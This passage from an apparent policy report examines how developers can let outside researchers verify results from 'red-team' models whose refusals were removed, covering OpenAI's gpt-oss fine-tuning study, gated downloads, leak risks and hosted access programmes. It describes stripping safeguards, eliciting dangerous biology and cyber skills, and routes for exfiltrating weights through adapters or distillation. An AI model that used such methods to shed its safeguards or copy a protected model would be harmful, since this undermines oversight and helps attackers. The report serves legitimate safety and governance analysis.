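Most of the claims in the last group justified the release. An outside team could train its own version of gpt-oss and compare its scores with OpenAI's. A different result would raise doubts about OpenAI's figures but wouldn't show which team had made the mistake.

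OpenAI's research paper and model card differ in three places. In the paper, the biology version scores one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge exam, but in the card o3 ranks first. The paper implies that some models made progress on the cyber ranges with hints, while the card states that none did. The paper attributes the 54% expert score on ProtocolQA to an expert at the 80th percentile, while the card calls it a consensus score. Wallace and colleagues warn that the numbers aren't exactly comparable because they tested a near-final copy and the card covers the release version. That might account for the first difference and perhaps the second. None of the differences would change the conclusion, but nobody outside OpenAI can explain them without the test records.

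An outside tester makes the findings more credible, especially if it publishes its own account. For gpt-oss, SecureBio's scores appeared in OpenAI's paper. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later closed model from OpenAI, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* announced a full technical report on SecureBio's own website, with all the benchmark scores and the method. The testing covered both the version intended for launch and a "railfree" (helpful-only) version. Readers can compare such a report with the developer's claims, but they still have to trust the developer that the tested version matches the launched one. SecureBio describes the version it tested as one "that was stated to be" representative of the launch.

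Findings about an ordinary open-weight model are much easier to verify. In July 2026, two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives July 16 as the model's release date and July 27 as the latest date for releasing its weights. According to the news site Forkast, the two bodies found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to exploit computer systems, and that it helped with offensive work "without pushback".

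After the weights were released on July 27, other teams could send K3 similar requests and see whether it complied. They didn't need a red-team version, because the claim concerned the public model. But few could run K3 on their own machines. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, compared with 61 gigabytes for gpt-oss. Forkast also notes that the findings were preliminary, had wide margins of error, and came from a simulated environment with no defenders. Those cautions apply to the measurements of K3's skill at attack, and it is easier to confirm whether the model refuses a request.

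### Errors in opposite directions

A red-team model's reported score can be too low because the team didn't draw out the model's full ability, or too high because the grading was loose. If the model stays private, readers can't detect either error from the published score alone.

Refusals are the simplest cause of a low score. In another test report, SecureBio found that two leading closed models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests, but did better than the model being tested on the questions they answered. Suppose a model refuses 60% of an exam and gets 70% of the rest right. It scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% if the testers count refusals as failures, and 70% if they score only the answered questions. The 70% may be too high, because the model might have refused the hardest questions.

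Removing refusals fixes this problem but leaves a larger one, since a team can always stop its specialist training too early. Wallace and colleagues say their own attempt may have fallen short because they had fairly little training data, which covered the skills unevenly, the software around the model was basic, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They had some evidence that this last omission was minor, since OpenAI's o4-mini, which had seen about twice as much biology-related data, did no better on biology tests once its refusals were removed. But this evidence comes from only one pair of models, which also differed in other ways.

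Loose grading is harder to notice from a results table. OpenAI used AI models to mark many of the written answers. If the model really gets a share a of the questions right, and the grader rejects a share m of correct answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, the reported score is:

reported score = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

If a model answers 20% of the questions correctly, and the grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 15% of wrong ones, the reported score is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 31%, more than one and a half times the true score. The same 31% could come from an accurately graded model that answers 31% correctly, or from one that could have reached 50% with better training. This error is largest for the weakest, least dangerous models, because they give more wrong answers for a lenient grader to accept.

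OpenAI had a biosecurity expert check the automatic grader for the long-form questions, but doesn't say how often the two agreed. Anyone with the raw outputs could regrade them. A model with a browser can look up the answers, so OpenAI blocked the sites that held them and reviewed suspicious cases by hand. Despite such precautions, an early version of ProtocolQA overstated performance, according to METR, and OpenAI had to correct the test and rerun all the models.

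Both errors benefit someone. Weak elicitation helps a developer that wants to release a model, and it can happen without dishonesty. A team under deadline has little reason to keep testing once the scores look safe, but good reason to check again if they look dangerous. Loose grading helps people whose case depends on the danger, including campaigners for tighter rules, researchers who want attention for an alarming result, and companies whose closed models compete with free ones. OpenAI sells closed models and was about to release an open one, so it had some interest in both errors. There is no sign that it skewed the results either way, but anyone who suspected it would have little evidence to examine.

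Releasing a dangerous model is a worse error than withholding a harmless one, because a lab can later release a model it held back but can't recall one it has released. A reassuring score from a private red-team model therefore needs more supporting evidence than an alarming one.

### How much of the method to describe

With the weights private, the evidence for the findings has to come mainly from the description of the method, and a description detailed enough to convince an expert might also help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues decided to share only "high-level details" and not to release the red-team weights. They acknowledge that even this gives adversaries some information, but judge that openness about the process is worth more.

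The paper's "high-level" description is more detailed than one might expect, since it names the public datasets the researchers used and the general kind of training that worked. This would save a reader some false starts, though a specialist would most likely have guessed the general direction. Anyone trying to repeat the work would still lack OpenAI's private data, its training software and the many small settings that determine whether such a project succeeds. These would probably cost the most to replace.

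A useful rule is to describe the effort and its results in full, and the instructions hardly at all. For a study like this one, a method description could include:

- the attacker's assumed skills, data and budget, and how much of that budget the team actually spent;
- the kinds and amounts of training data, without the data;
- how the scores changed during training, so that readers can see whether they were still rising when the team stopped;
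- the approaches that failed, in general terms, with the size of any gain;
- the share of wrong answers that were really refusals, before and after the modification;
- who or what graded the answers, and how often a human expert disagreed;
- the score that would have counted as dangerous, written down before the test.

The team would withhold the hazardous data, the working code, the exact training settings and any test questions that themselves point towards a weapon. Some of the details it would publish do help an attacker a little. For instance, he could use a cost figure to judge whether he can afford the project. These details still seem worth publishing when the red-team model turned out to be weak, because an attacker gains less from them and readers need more proof that the team tried. When the model has alarming abilities, an attacker gains more and readers need less proof, so a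 shorter description will do.

By this standard, the gpt-oss study covers the attacker, the failed approaches and the effect of refusals well, but it is weaker on cost. It assumes that the attacker has a seven-figure budget, and OpenAI left estimates of the actual cost for later. Readers therefore can't tell whether the biology version took a million dollars of computing or a small fraction of that, which directly affects how many attackers could afford to make one.

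Publishing too little detail also holds back people working on defences. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, with no visible effect on the model's test scores. Other researchers have found that filtering greatly reduces what a model knows about biological threats. Casper and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on how developers filter the data. They find precise comparisons difficult because model cards often omit details such as how much data the developer removed and how much computing the filtering used. Neither figure would be much use to someone planning an attack.

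## Giving the weights to vetted researchers

Readers of a study like OpenAI's can't run the red-team models it describes. The developers could send the weights to researchers who have passed a check and accepted conditions. Those researchers could do nearly everything that publishing the weights would allow. Someone who wanted to misuse the models would have to fool the people doing the check or get a copy from an approved researcher.

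A gated download is worth the trouble mainly for a model with new dangerous skills. Others can easily remake a helpful-only model, so gating one would mostly inconvenience honest applicants.

### From application to deletion

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, set out a vetting procedure for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. Their procedure covers AI tools trained on biological data, such as models that design proteins, but choosing recipients for a red-team model poses much the same problem. They sort tools into four risk levels. Anyone may download a tool at the lowest level. Their example of a tool at the highest level is a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory data. They would give the full version of such a model only to identifiable people with a legitimate affiliation and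 a specific project that requires it.

Researchers start by submitting an application with their name, institution and project, and ideally a list of everyone else who would handle the weights. They should also explain why a public model or hosted access wouldn't be enough, because many projects can use one of those instead.

The reviewers then verify the applicant's identity. Carter and Butchello suggest a phone or video call, or checking government identification. To confirm the affiliation, reviewers can ask for an institutional email address, look up an unfamiliar institution's website, and search for publications or conference talks. For the riskiest tools, they can also ask for grant documents and contact someone else at the institution who knows about the project. Contacting a colleague takes little effort and is probably among the most useful checks, because an impostor can forge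 a letter or take over an email account but will find it harder to fake a colleague whom the reviewers chose. When an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, DNA synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, often also request signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

Reviewing a project's purpose requires someone who knows the field, because an honest project may still not need this particular model. For instance, a student studying how narrow training changes a model's internals could use one of the many published models with harmless flaws.

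Carter and Butchello's checklist for applicants doesn't cover computer security. For a red-team model that would be a serious gap, because weights can be stolen from reputable researchers too. A famous professor whose server has forty user accounts may be a greater risk than an unknown researcher with one offline machine. Reviewers should ask which machine would hold the weights, who can log in to it, whether it connects to the internet and where the backups go.

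If the reviewers approve, the applicant signs terms. For tools at the two higher risk levels, Carter and Butchello would forbid recipients from passing them on, and they suggest requiring a signature instead of a click on an "agree" button. The terms for a red-team model should also cover versions the researcher makes from it, because a compressed or further trained copy is as dangerous as the original. The terms should set a date for deletion and require the researcher to report a suspected theft immediately. They shouldn't give the makers a veto over what the researcher publishes about the model's scores, because the independent check would then lose its value. Carter and Butchello found that no standard licence exists for biological AI tools, so each organisation has to pay lawyers to write one.

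The makers can simply send an encrypted file or give a named account access to a private download page. They can mark each copy differently to trace leaks, although a recipient with the full model may be able to remove the mark.

At the end of the project, the researcher deletes the weights and confirms this in writing. The makers can't verify the deletion, since a copy of even gpt-oss-120b fits on a cheap memory stick.

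### What automatic, manual and committee approval can detect

Hugging Face lets anyone who uploads a model restrict access to it. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, applicants must log in and share their username and email address with the model's authors, who can also ask for details such as employer, country and intended use. The site grants access immediately by default, so authors who want to decide each case themselves have to switch to manual approval.

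| Kind of approval | What the reviewers see | What they can detect | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Nobody reviews the form | Nothing before the download; the authors get a list of names and email addresses afterwards | Anyone willing to type a false answer |
| Manual, by the model's authors | The form, plus whatever they look up or ask | Blank answers, invented institutions, projects that make no sense | A competent impostor; weak security, unless they ask about it |
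| Committee | Documents, references and a project plan, read by people with different expertise | Most false credentials; projects that don't need the weights; careless storage plans | A qualified person who lies about their intentions; a later theft |

Automatic approval screens nobody, but it may deter people who mean harm and don't want to leave an email address, and it lets the authors warn users if they discover a fault. A throwaway address defeats both purposes, and automatic approval is close to worthless as a barrier for a dangerous model. The site can also block users in the European Union, but it identifies them by IP address, which is easy to disguise.

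Another convenient feature could give researchers access to models they were never vetted for. Organisations with a paid subscription can put several models behind a single request. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, approval then covers every model in the collection, including future ones. A researcher approved for a mild early version would automatically get access to its much more dangerous successor if the laboratory added it to the same collection.

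A committee could screen applicants at its own pace, with its own documents, and leave the host to deliver the files, so it wouldn't need its own website to distribute them. Hugging Face gives Llama 2 as an example of screening outside its platform, with a script passing on the decisions. When Meta first released the model, applicants had to request access on Meta's site.

Careful review takes time, though. Carter and Butchello think that a university group, especially one with high staff turnover, could find it hard to keep up even a basic check of email and affiliation over the years, and that the more demanding checks would take extra resources. Two years after a red-team project ends, the team may have no one to answer applications.

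### After the transfer

Hugging Face lets authors withdraw a user's access at any time without notice. This stops further downloads from the site but does not affect files the user has already downloaded. Toh and Jain (2026) make the same point about public releases in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, and a vetted researcher's copy is no easier to monitor than a public one.

Gated access can therefore reduce risk only by selecting people who are unlikely to misuse or lose the weights, and by threatening them with penalties if they do. The threat works best on a researcher with a career, a grant and an employer to lose, and does nothing to deter a burglar or a hostile intelligence service. It also requires the makers to find out who leaked the weights and to be willing to act.

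Licence terms alone are a weak deterrent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says they are often hard to enforce, and gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this. A signed agreement with a known person at a known university is easier to enforce than a public licence, but the advantage is probably much smaller if the university is abroad.

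Meta's first LLaMA model is the best-known case of gated access failing. In February 2023, Meta made the weights available to researchers it said it would approve case by case, CyberScoop reported. On March 3, about a week after Meta began receiving requests, someone posted a download link on 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Copies spread quickly, and someone asked Meta to add the link to its GitHub page. That June, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) asked Meta in a letter how it had assessed the risk of the release and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model.

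LLaMA was an ordinary research model, and Meta wanted to share it fairly widely. A project that admitted five carefully chosen teams would probably have a lower risk of a leak. But once the link to LLaMA's weights was public, Meta's vetting of the other recipients no longer limited who could get them.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that each holder of the weights has the same chance p of leaking them in a given year, through dishonesty, carelessness or theft, and that leaks happen independently. With n holders over t years:

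chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If p is 1%, an invented figure for illustration, the results are:

| Holders | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 50 | 39% | 63% | 92% |

A single leak would make the model public, so its makers have to worry about the least careful holder. Fifty holders would be as safe as five only if each were ten times less likely to leak.

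The formula probably makes large groups look safer than they are. The makers will tend to choose the people they know best first, so later recipients are likely to be riskier. A "holder" may also be a laboratory where ten people can copy the file, and five such laboratories are closer to fifty holders than to five. Because nobody can confirm a deletion, a researcher whose project ended last year may still have to be counted as a holder. But if several holders keep their copies with the same cloud company, one break-in could expose them all. Leaks would then tend to happen together, and for the same p the chance of at least one would be lower than the formula gives.

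The risk of a leak should be judged over the period when keeping the model private is useful. If ordinary open-weight models are likely to match a specialist red-team model within two years, then on these figures five holders have about a 90% chance of keeping it private until then. With fifty holders, the model is more likely than not to leak first. Giving that many holders access is more like delayed publication, and the makers should judge it that way.

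### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists have tried to set up a similar channel for dangerous information. In 2011 two teams, one Dutch and one American, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The virus had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, and the papers the teams submitted to *Science* and *Nature* contained details that might help someone make a form that spread between people.

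The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel whose members had security clearance, for advice. In December 2011, all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals remove key parts, which researchers could then obtain if they needed to know them (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The board had no legal power to impose this (*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), but the journals and the researchers agreed. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government provide a written plan for giving the missing details to all responsible scientists who asked for them.

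The government never set up such a channel. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details, and that "no agency was willing to take it on". The people who most needed the information were spread across many countries, and any American body in charge would have had to decide which foreign scientists to trust. Some also worried that controlling the research could undermine cooperation under the treaty that bans biological weapons.

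In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries, meeting at the World Health Organization, called for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the board to look at revised manuscripts with more information about how easily the viruses spread. The board's consensus was that the work was less dangerous than it had first seemed, and it changed its mind and recommended publishing in full. *Nature* published its paper online on May 2. Without a channel for sharing the details only with people who needed them, the board had to choose between full publication and withholding the details even from those people, though the missing channel alone did not decide the matter.

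A red-team project has an easier task, because its makers can set up a small gated-access program without a government's help. They can still run into the board's problem if they finish the model before looking for someone to run the program. The US policy of March 2012 moved the review of such biological research to the proposal stage, partly because it is almost impossible to control the spread of a manuscript once it is written. The makers of a red-team model could likewise agree on who will handle applications, and who will pay for that work, before they start training.

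A more recent case suggests that this can work. Microsoft researchers and their partners found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins such as ricin so that DNA companies' screening systems missed them. They published the study in *Science* in October 2025 but restricted access to the sensitive data and code. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the requests. Successful applicants sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. The material is sorted into tiers by hazard, and the plan allows for releasing it once the danger has passed and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

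Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, so the plan has an organisation willing to do the work and a way to pay for it, both of which the H5N1 proposal lacked. Microsoft's account doesn't include the number of people who have applied or the number the committee has refused. The case shows that a leading journal will accept this kind of gated access, but not yet that the access is fair or secure.

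### Who gets left out, and who should decide

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A researcher without a university email address, a long list of publications or a well-known employer fails several of the usual checks. One expert they interviewed added that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

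Complaints about existing gates suggest that refused applicants don't always learn what went wrong. On Hugging Face, a user who gives his affiliation as the Harbin Institute of Technology in China asked Meta to reconsider after it refused him access to SAM 3, a computer-vision model (hallowheart, in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*). A self-described independent researcher made a similar appeal in landrock0720's *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*. These are the users' own accounts, and Meta may have had good reasons, but both users were left asking what information was missing or how to correct it. The software can also cause the problem. A group that hosts gated medical models for a Stanford laboratory complained in the forum thread *Gated Models* that applicants it turned down for mistakes in their forms couldn't see why.

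A company that decides who gets access to its own red-team model can refuse the critics most likely to find fault with its results, and it can always give security as the reason. Even if it never does this, outsiders can't rule it out, so a favourable finding from a friendly laboratory will convince fewer people.

The obvious remedy is to let someone other than the developer decide who gets the weights. Toh and Jain consider a closely related question, who should assign AI systems to access tiers, and recommend an independent evaluation body. They find that developers are fast but lack independent verification, while regulators have authority but are slow and imprecise. For a single red-team model, the body could be a small committee at a non-profit, as with IBBIS. A government laboratory would have better computers and more lawyers, but Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that foreign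 researchers might find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government.

An outside committee removes the makers' conflict of interest, but it may keep the bias towards famous institutions. Its members will be blamed if someone they approved leaks the weights, while hardly anyone will notice the good research lost when they refuse an applicant, so they will be tempted to refuse when in doubt. To counter this, the committee could publish its criteria in advance, give a reason for each refusal and have a different person hear appeals. It could also publish how many applicants it accepts and rejects from each country and type of institution. Carter and Butchello's interviewees asked for flexible criteria, human review rather than purely automated checks, and free or cheap access.

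Fairness and secrecy still conflict. On the figures above, going from ten holders to twenty raises the yearly chance of a leak from about 10% to 18%, even if the new ten all deserve access. Excluded researchers could instead work with an institution that already has the weights, so that the number of people who benefit grows faster than the number of copies. This would help less if the institution expected to control the results.

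### Research that needs the weights in hand

The most effective way to limit the number of people who hold the weights is to send them only to those whose work requires them. Many applicants can work without the weights. Hosted access lets them send prompts and read the answers, which is enough to put new questions to the model, measure how often it refuses or repeat a published test. Someone who doubts the grading needs the raw outputs and may not need the model at all.

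The researchers with the strongest claim to the weights are those who read or alter the model's internal calculations in ways that a host's interface doesn't support. Teams that want to test the makers' elicitation by training the model further may also need the weights. Some hosts let customers train a model without downloading it, but usually only with methods the host has chosen. Solaiman and colleagues point out that people who run a model locally can modify it without restriction.

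Another good reason to share the weights is to keep test material confidential. A government laboratory with secret questions about weapons can't send them to a company's server without revealing what it considers dangerous, so it would need the weights on its own machines. Such laboratories are also the most likely recipients to have secure machines and staff who face serious penalties for a leak.

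Convenience and cost are weaker reasons. A local copy saves a researcher from depending on someone else's server and may be cheaper over a long project, but the makers could meet most of those needs by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and paying for the computing. If the model could do serious harm, that is probably better than giving out another copy they can't get back.

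## Letting researchers use the model without holding its weights

If the makers of a red-team model give approved researchers only hosted access, no copy can leak from a researcher's laptop, and nobody has to trust that researchers have deleted their copies. But the researchers depend on the makers for every result.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this arrangement as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The controls are meant to prevent harmful use, and to stop the user from getting around them by modifying or copying the system. The idea relies on a model's weights being both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool when run on a suitable computer. A developer can therefore let people use the tool without giving them the information.

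Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same result by publishing some parts of a model and holding back others. Researchers at Microsoft tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't run the chatbot without replacing that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it for harmful purposes as well as harmless ones.

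He separates "use controls", which govern who may use a system and for what, from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop people from removing the use controls or building a version without them. A developer can put use controls in the software, for example by training the model to refuse, or in the procedures around it, for example by vetting users. The makers of a red-team model have removed the software controls, so they would have to rely on procedures and monitoring.

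### From a chat window to a locked room

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find the least access that each kind of safety research needs. They interviewed 12 researchers and sorted 66 papers by how the researchers had reached the models they studied:

| Research area | Own organisation's model | API only | Public weights | A mixture |
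|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as intended) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation (measuring ability and safety) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (resisting attacks and unfamiliar conditions) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Five of the six papers that used only an API were evaluations, and none was about interpretability. The counts partly reflect what hosts offered in early 2023, but they fit what the researchers said in interviews.

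The simplest level of access lets researchers send prompts automatically and collect the answers. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought this was enough for much evaluation work, although a PhD student complained that getting statistically significant results was expensive. But a red-team model gives harmful answers to anyone who can prompt it. Someone who needs help with one step of an attack can get it through a chat window as easily as from their own copy of the model, so even this level of access calls for vetting.

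A host can also reveal the probability that the model assigned to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities are especially useful to robustness researchers, who use them to guard against refusals, as in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, and to see whether a model that got a multiple-choice question wrong came close to choosing the right answer. But a dishonest user could also use the extra information in each response to train an imitation of the model more easily.

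Fine-tuning through an interface gives researchers more access. The researcher supplies training examples, the host trains a copy of the model on them, and the researcher queries the resulting model. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample involved this kind of training. For a red-team model, it is the main way to check elicitation without holding the weights.

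The result depends on the kind of training the host allows. Bucknall and Trager distinguish between training on examples, training with the researcher's own measure of error, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive. If an interface offers only the simplest kind, a researcher might prove that the makers' score was too low but couldn't show that it was high enough.

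The researcher might also make the model more dangerous by fine-tuning it. Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting disguised harmful training data as an open problem for ordinary fine-tuning services. Screening the data would make little sense here anyway, because a proper test of which dangerous capabilities can be elicited may require hazardous material. The host would instead have to know its researchers well and keep every fine-tuned version on its own machines.

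A host could run interpretability researchers' code alongside the model and send back the results. As Bucknall and Trager point out, researchers can do some experiments this way without seeing the model's internal activity. For example, they can train a probe, a small program that predicts something from that activity, or switch off part of the model and see how its answers change. A probe could be used to test whether a helpful-only model still recognizes a request as dangerous after it has stopped refusing. Because a researcher's code could be written to copy out the weights, the host has to isolate it and limit how much data leaves.

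A secure facility gives researchers the deepest access. They travel to a room where the weights are stored on an offline machine, work there with their own tools, and let staff check what they take away. Statistical agencies let economists use confidential records in much the same way. A visitor could do nearly everything that a download would allow, within the limits of the room's hardware. The checks would not stop a visitor from memorising a harmful answer. A secure room suits a week's audit better than a year of experiments. Travel costs and visa requirements would also exclude many of the people who already do badly in vetting.

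Whatever their level of access, researchers need to know what they are testing. Eight of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees complained about missing information. In one published study, the author attributed a model's behaviour to a type of training that uses human feedback, then learned from several credible sources that the model had never received it. The makers of a red-team model could describe each version exactly and give access to snapshots from different stages of training. They could also answer a limited number of queries about whether a particular text was in the training data, an option Bucknall and Trager mention for models in general. This would let outsiders check whether the training data included test questions, without giving them the hazardous data.

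### What the host gains and the researcher gives up

A host can keep logs, limit how much each person uses the model, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Logs are particularly useful for catching someone who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. Anthropic requires all traffic on its most capable class of models to be retained for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that work across many requests. It says it logs every time a person looks at the data, and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Rate limits slow down misuse that takes hundreds of attempts, but they also slow down evaluators who need hundreds of samples.

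These powers reduce the researcher's privacy somewhat. Every prompt reaches the organisation whose claims the researcher may be trying to refute, so it can anticipate a criticism and prepare a reply, or quietly block the awkward question. Anthropic is planning a partial remedy for its business customers. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, automated monitoring will examine prompts and responses that stay in the customer's own storage. A red-team project could go further by having an independent body hold the logs and open them only if the monitoring raised an alarm.

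Researchers also can't be sure that the model they used in March is the one they are using in June. A host can change the weights, a filter or a default setting between two runs. Bucknall and Trager recommend that hosts keep old versions running after newer ones come out. This should be easier for a red-team project than for a company, because the project has no product to improve. The project could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights file, so that an auditor with access to the machine could confirm that the file hadn't changed.

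Independence is harder to protect, because a researcher who will need the same host next year has some reason to be tactful, even if no contract requires it. In a 2026 forum discussion, *Model access for third-parties*, commenters argued over whether outside evaluators should say publicly what restrictions they work under. One thought it reasonable to keep quiet about special access, because AI companies don't want other groups to start asking for it too. Another was baffled that safety groups would make the companies' arguments for them. A commenter familiar with METR wrote that its agreement with the company would determine what METR could disclose, although its reports always state which version it tested.

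### Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies already offer less restricted models to selected customers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced an early program of this kind in February. The company proposed relaxing its safeguards for people who verified their identity, so that it would not block legitimate defenders, as providers' filters later blocked Hugging Face's staff. It also set aside $10 million in API credits for defensive security work. In April, OpenAI added more tiers and gave customers in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra training in cybersecurity.

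By August the programme was called Daybreak and had two levels. Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the external filters that screen security requests. Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at tasks such as finding unknown software flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, including ones about bypassing logins and gaining extra privileges on a computer:

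| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself still refused. The test measures willingness, and the specialist training had a more mixed effect on skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but Sol did better on a harder version of that task under the standard step limit. GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses less and has extra training in attack, which makes it the nearest commercial equivalent to the more dangerous kind of red-team model.

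OpenAI controls Daybreak through identity checks, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. From September 1, individual users also had to log in with a physical security key. This is a sensible precaution for any hosted red-team model because, without one, anyone who steals a vetted researcher's password gets the same access as the researcher.

OpenAI's narrower biology programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and how they plan to use the model. Accepted institutions get more detailed answers on subjects with both beneficial and harmful uses, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons and monitors for abuse.

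Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, is the public version. When its filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, and it went first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic planned a version for selected biologists with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place. By the time of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists.

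Separating permissions by field would suit a red-team model with several dangerous skills, because a virologist checking its biology score doesn't need its hacking ability. In other ways these programmes are a poor fit for research on the model itself, because they serve people who want to use a model for their own work. A commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that people who want to study a model have a greater need for fine-tuning and access to its internals. Other commenters said the companies rarely give outsiders helpful-only versions, though METR did get one of GPT-5.6 Sol for its tests before the launch.

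### When the host withdraws access

In August 2026, some Daybreak Blue users lost access. Several wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that this happened without warning on or around August 19. One had used Daybreak Blue for one day, another for more than a month. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected a limited set of users, who would need to verify themselves again.

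OpenAI says on its help page that it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It calls this its own error and apologises. The wording suggests that something went wrong when these users were approved, but OpenAI doesn't say whether any of them were unqualified. Reapplying did not guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI says that its support staff can't override or explain a verification result, and that there are no appeals.

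Several users reported that they followed the instructions and still failed. One said that after three rejections the site wouldn't let him start again. Nobody has verified these accounts, and some of the users may not have met the current requirements. But OpenAI doesn't dispute that it approved people, withdrew the approval because of its own mistake and made them reapply with no promise of success. A researcher midway through a comparison would have had a partial data set and no way to complete it.

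A host can also lose control over who uses its model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to disable both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026) because it couldn't verify people's nationality in real time (Mitchell, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, 2026). Two weeks later, the government let a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide at the start of July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

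A red-team project that hosts its own model should commit in writing to a fixed period of access. The commitment would need an exception for suspected misuse, but the project could promise to explain any suspension and allow an appeal to someone outside the project. A second institution could hold a copy of the weights and take over if the original host closed. This adds another holder who might leak the weights, but it protects researchers who depend on the service. To protect access from a government order, the second institution would probably have to be in another country, and sending the weights there may be illegal.

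### What changes when the base model is public

OpenAI and Anthropic are protecting models whose weights they have never published, so a person denied access to Daybreak Red can't download GPT-5.6 Sol and retrain it instead. The weights of gpt-oss are already public, so anyone denied access to a hosted red-team version can still download the original and retrain that. The host therefore controls access only to the changes made to the base model. As with a gated download, those changes are worth protecting mainly if they add new dangerous skills.

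That difference can be easier to steal than a complete closed model. If a host lets each researcher take away at most 100 megabytes of results a day, a thief would need 610 days to smuggle out all 61 gigabytes of gpt-oss-120b. But he already has the base model, so he needs only the changes. Teams often save money by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. If the add-on is 300 megabytes, he could take it in three days.

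A researcher could copy the model's skill by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic checks requests to Fable 5 for signs of distillation and sends suspicious ones to a weaker model. Someone copying a hosted red-team model would start with the same open-weight base, which already has all the general knowledge, and would need only enough answers to teach the missing specialism. The number needed probably varies a great deal with the skill. The makers could estimate it before opening the service by trying to distill the model themselves, then limit each researcher to well below that number of answers.

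Honest researchers benefit from the public base model too. They can develop and debug their tests on their own copy and use the hosted model only for the final runs. This reduces the cost, gives the host fewer prompts to monitor and keeps the researchers' failed ideas private.

### Halfway technologies

Some technical methods give users part of a model, or a copy they can't run freely. Casper and colleagues discuss three of these methods as possible steps before a full release, but all three currently have serious limits.

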